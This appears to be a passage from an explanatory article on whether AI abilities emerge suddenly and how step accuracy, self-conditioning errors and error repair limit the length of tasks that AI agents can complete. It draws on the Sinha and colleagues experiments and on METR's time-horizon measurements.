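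Zhao recommends that before researchers claim an ability is emergent, they use a continuous score where possible, separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples from them, and look for internal measures that change before the visible jump. Removing the examples matters because an apparent new ability may be a combination of memory, knowledge of language and the use of patterns in the prompt.

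### Warning of dangerous abilities

Schaeffer and colleagues say in their introduction that the question matters for safety because, if abilities emerge unpredictably, larger models might acquire dangerous ones without warning. Wei likewise ends his reply by saying that emergence includes risks as well as abilities, so he is keen to see work on predicting it.

Even if the mirage argument is right, a larger model may have a dangerous ability that a smaller one lacked. If exact match hid steady progress toward that ability, a measure such as token accuracy could have warned evaluators earlier. An evaluator who tests only for complete success would miss that warning.

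Partial credit may give little or no warning when the loss curve itself bends or a mechanism forms at an unpredictable time. Barak's point about unknown parts matters especially for dangerous tasks that no model has yet completed, because evaluators may have no worked solution to them. They would then have to guess which component skills to test, and might leave out the one holding the model back.

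## The same arithmetic over the steps of a long task

An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many actions, also has to get a series of things right. If we count steps instead of tokens, p is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, and L is the number of steps. If p is the same at every step and the agent can't undo a mistake, it completes the task with probability p^L. So far we have fixed L and asked how accuracy rises with p, but we can also fix the probability of completing the task and ask how long the task can be.

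### The horizon formula

Setting p^H equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p),

where H is the horizon, the number of steps at which the agent's success rate has fallen to s.

| Step accuracy p | Horizon at s = 50% | Horizon at s = 80% | Horizon at s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

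Halving the error rate roughly doubles the 50% horizon, as it did for answer length. Raising the step accuracy p by half a percentage point, from 0.99 to 0.995, is enough for one doubling, and the next needs only another quarter of a point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow. A graph of step accuracy would level off near 100% while the length of feasible tasks kept doubling.

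The horizon has no apparent threshold. Because −ln p is the loss per step, the 50% horizon is 0.69 divided by that loss. If the loss follows the power law we used for tokens, the horizon grows in proportion to N^a. With a = 0.5, making a model ten times larger makes its horizon 3.2 times as long, whatever its starting size. A plot of the horizon against model size on logarithmic axes is therefore a straight line, even though the same improvement makes accuracy on twenty-step tasks seem to jump.

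Sinha and colleagues derived the formula by assuming, as LeCun did in his argument about long outputs, that step accuracy is constant and that models don't correct their own errors. They then ran experiments to see how models behave.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan or didn't know something. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only how reliably models carry out a plan, so they supplied both the plan and the knowledge. The knowledge was a dictionary in the prompt that gave each of a set of five-letter English words a whole number from −99 to 99. The researchers supplied the plan by naming a word in each turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

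The test covered four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. If accuracy had started at 99% and stayed there, about half of the runs would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns.

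Larger models lasted longer in both families, although most models started out about equally accurate. The gains from size showed no sign of shrinking, but with at most four sizes per family, the researchers did not try to fit a scaling law.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The fall could therefore be due to the growing length of the text or to the model's own mistakes in it.

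To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, but the drop was smaller for larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) had nearly perfect accuracy. When the history contained errors, accuracy dropped further, even for these large models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

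So step accuracy was not constant, and errors were not independent. Only the change in step accuracy can explain the short horizons, because Sinha and colleagues' horizon counts a run as failed at its first mistake. As with tokens, only accuracy after a correct history enters the product. Self-conditioning lowers accuracy on turns after a mistake, so it would matter most in tasks where an agent can still recover.

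Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models that didn't reason first, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The researchers also tested how many words models could add correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the large models got beyond six. With it, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula, Gemini's step accuracy was 99.81% and GPT-5's was 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length. These accuracies are effective rates, since a model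 may have corrected some of its mistakes while reasoning.

### Half-lives measured in human time

Most real work doesn't divide into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon in the same way.

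Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed treating each minute of human time as a step with a constant chance of failure. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds at a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon acts as a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. By the same formula, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

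For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, reports that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the typical ratio was between 0.17 and 0.25.

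Claude Opus 4.5's results were much further from the prediction. METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, and a constant failure rate would have given an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. Taken literally, the two horizons imply that the agent fails at a rate of 0.83% per minute over the first 27 minutes and 0.18% per minute from then until the 50% horizon.

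One model's ratio is weak evidence, because the 95% interval for the longer horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns readers to take such intervals seriously. But a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a similar ratio on a larger set of tasks. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The March note also gives two adjusted estimates, discussed below.

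| Model and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Opus 4.6, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.6, adjusted, same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.19 |

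The figure of 1 hour 10 minutes is calculated from METR's statement that its adjustment raised the 80% horizon by 9%. METR has since tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### How the fitted curve affects the ratio

METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It fits one curve to all of a model's results,

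success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

and reads both horizons from it. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio depends only on β, which sets how steeply success falls with length. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a β of about 0.58.

Results on very short tasks can therefore change a horizon many hours long. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fit. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results had improved.

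Errors in task lengths also flatten the curve. If METR lists a task at 20 minutes when it takes people an hour, an agent that fails it is recorded as failing a short task. METR estimates that 80% of single human timings fall within about a factor of three of the true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR relies on a researcher's estimate, which is noisier. In the newer set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Correcting for this noise raises Opus 4.6's ratio from 0.10 to 0.17, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

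A separate β for each model may add more noise than information. METR found that a single β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate ones did. The single β gives every model the same ratio, about 0.19, which suggests that part of Opus 4.5's unusually large gap was due to chance.

Even so, 0.19 is well below 0.32, and the shape of METR's curve can't explain the rest of the gap. If every task had the same constant failure rate and METR knew the lengths exactly, its fit would, with enough data, have a β above 1, because the log odds of success would fall faster than the log of length rises. The ratio would then be above 0.25.

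### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

The most plausible remaining explanation is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent could have a constant failure rate within each task, but a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 18 hours on the other 60%. At 27 minutes, it would succeed on about half of the hard tasks and nearly all of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it would succeed on almost none of the hard tasks and 83% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. These invented half-lives reproduce both of Opus 4.5's horizons. The average failure rate falls with length only because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the successes as tasks get longer.

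Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of constant failure rates can produce METR's curve exactly. A ratio of 0.25 or less is therefore compatible with a constant failure rate on every task.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks give direct evidence that difficulty varies this much. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at all the repeated attempts by 26 models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, a model's attempts at a task should all have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%.

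They also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the failure rate per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would have fifteen times as much accumulated risk as a 2-minute one. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon falls within this range, so a small change in success rates can move it a long way.

Researchers disagree about how variation in difficulty among tasks of similar length affects the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled this variation explicitly and calculated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. In the comments, contributors to METR's work replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar model that gave recent agents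 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

The disagreement is even larger at higher success rates. Given Opus 4.5's two published figures, METR's curve implies a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes implies about 4 minutes. METR says it can't estimate 99% horizons without about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths.

### Does the failure rate change within a task?

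By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall with task length. The rate appeared to fall for every model, so Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. Zhao replies that the curve can't show this, because tasks of unequal difficulty would produce the same pattern.

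Repeated attempts can distinguish the two. If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, it is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts as it is to succeed in one attempt at a similar task twice as long. This also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. The task length at which the agent has, say, a 50% chance of succeeding in one attempt should therefore be twice the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in both of two. A ratio below two suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, and a ratio above two suggests that it falls.

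Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no model with a gap significantly larger than two in any of the main analyses. On the original tasks, the gap was significantly smaller than two for all five of the strongest models. This result was less stable on the newer tasks. It held for three of the five strong models for which Zhao could compare attempts made at different times, and for none of ten models when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times.

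The test assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which the data can't confirm. It also treats a short task as if it were the opening part of a longer one. If difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time from one task to the next, the gap would shrink even if the failure rate stayed constant during each task. To settle this, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did so with a running sum, and accuracy fell as the task went on.

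### When an agent can repair its mistakes

An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, see the error and fix it. A step then fails only if the agent makes a mistake and doesn't correct it. If it makes a mistake with probability ε and repairs a share f of its mistakes,

p = 1 − ε × (1 − f).

With a 1% error rate and no repair, the 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is 69 steps. Repairing half the mistakes doubles it to 138, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 693. Repairing mistakes can therefore extend the horizon as much as making fewer of them. But if the agent also spoils 0.1% of its correct steps by "fixing" them, the horizon falls from 693 to about 348.

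Repair of this kind leaves the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at 0.32 as long as ε and f stay the same throughout the task, because the effective failure rate is still constant. The ratio changes only if mistakes become easier or harder to repair as the task goes on, or if some tasks allow more repair than others.

An agent can also check its work in blocks. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 140 steps without a mistake 24% of the time. If a perfect check follows every ten steps and the agent may redo a failed block once, the figure rises to 88%, for about 10% more work. The 88% figure assumes the second try is independent of the first, but the unanimous results on METR's tasks suggest that an agent often fails the same task again for the same reason. Self-conditioning is another reason to remove the failed attempt from the text before trying again.

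Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of METR's horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. In transcripts of failed runs, they found that a newer model repeated actions that had already failed less often than GPT-4 did. They did not measure what share of mistakes each model repaired, so we can't put their finding into the formula.

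People may still be better at recovering. Ord notes that in METR's data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, it would have fallen to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was above 20%. People may catch more of their earlier mistakes, or the data may simply mix stronger and weaker workers, which flattens the curve just as mixing easy and hard tasks does.
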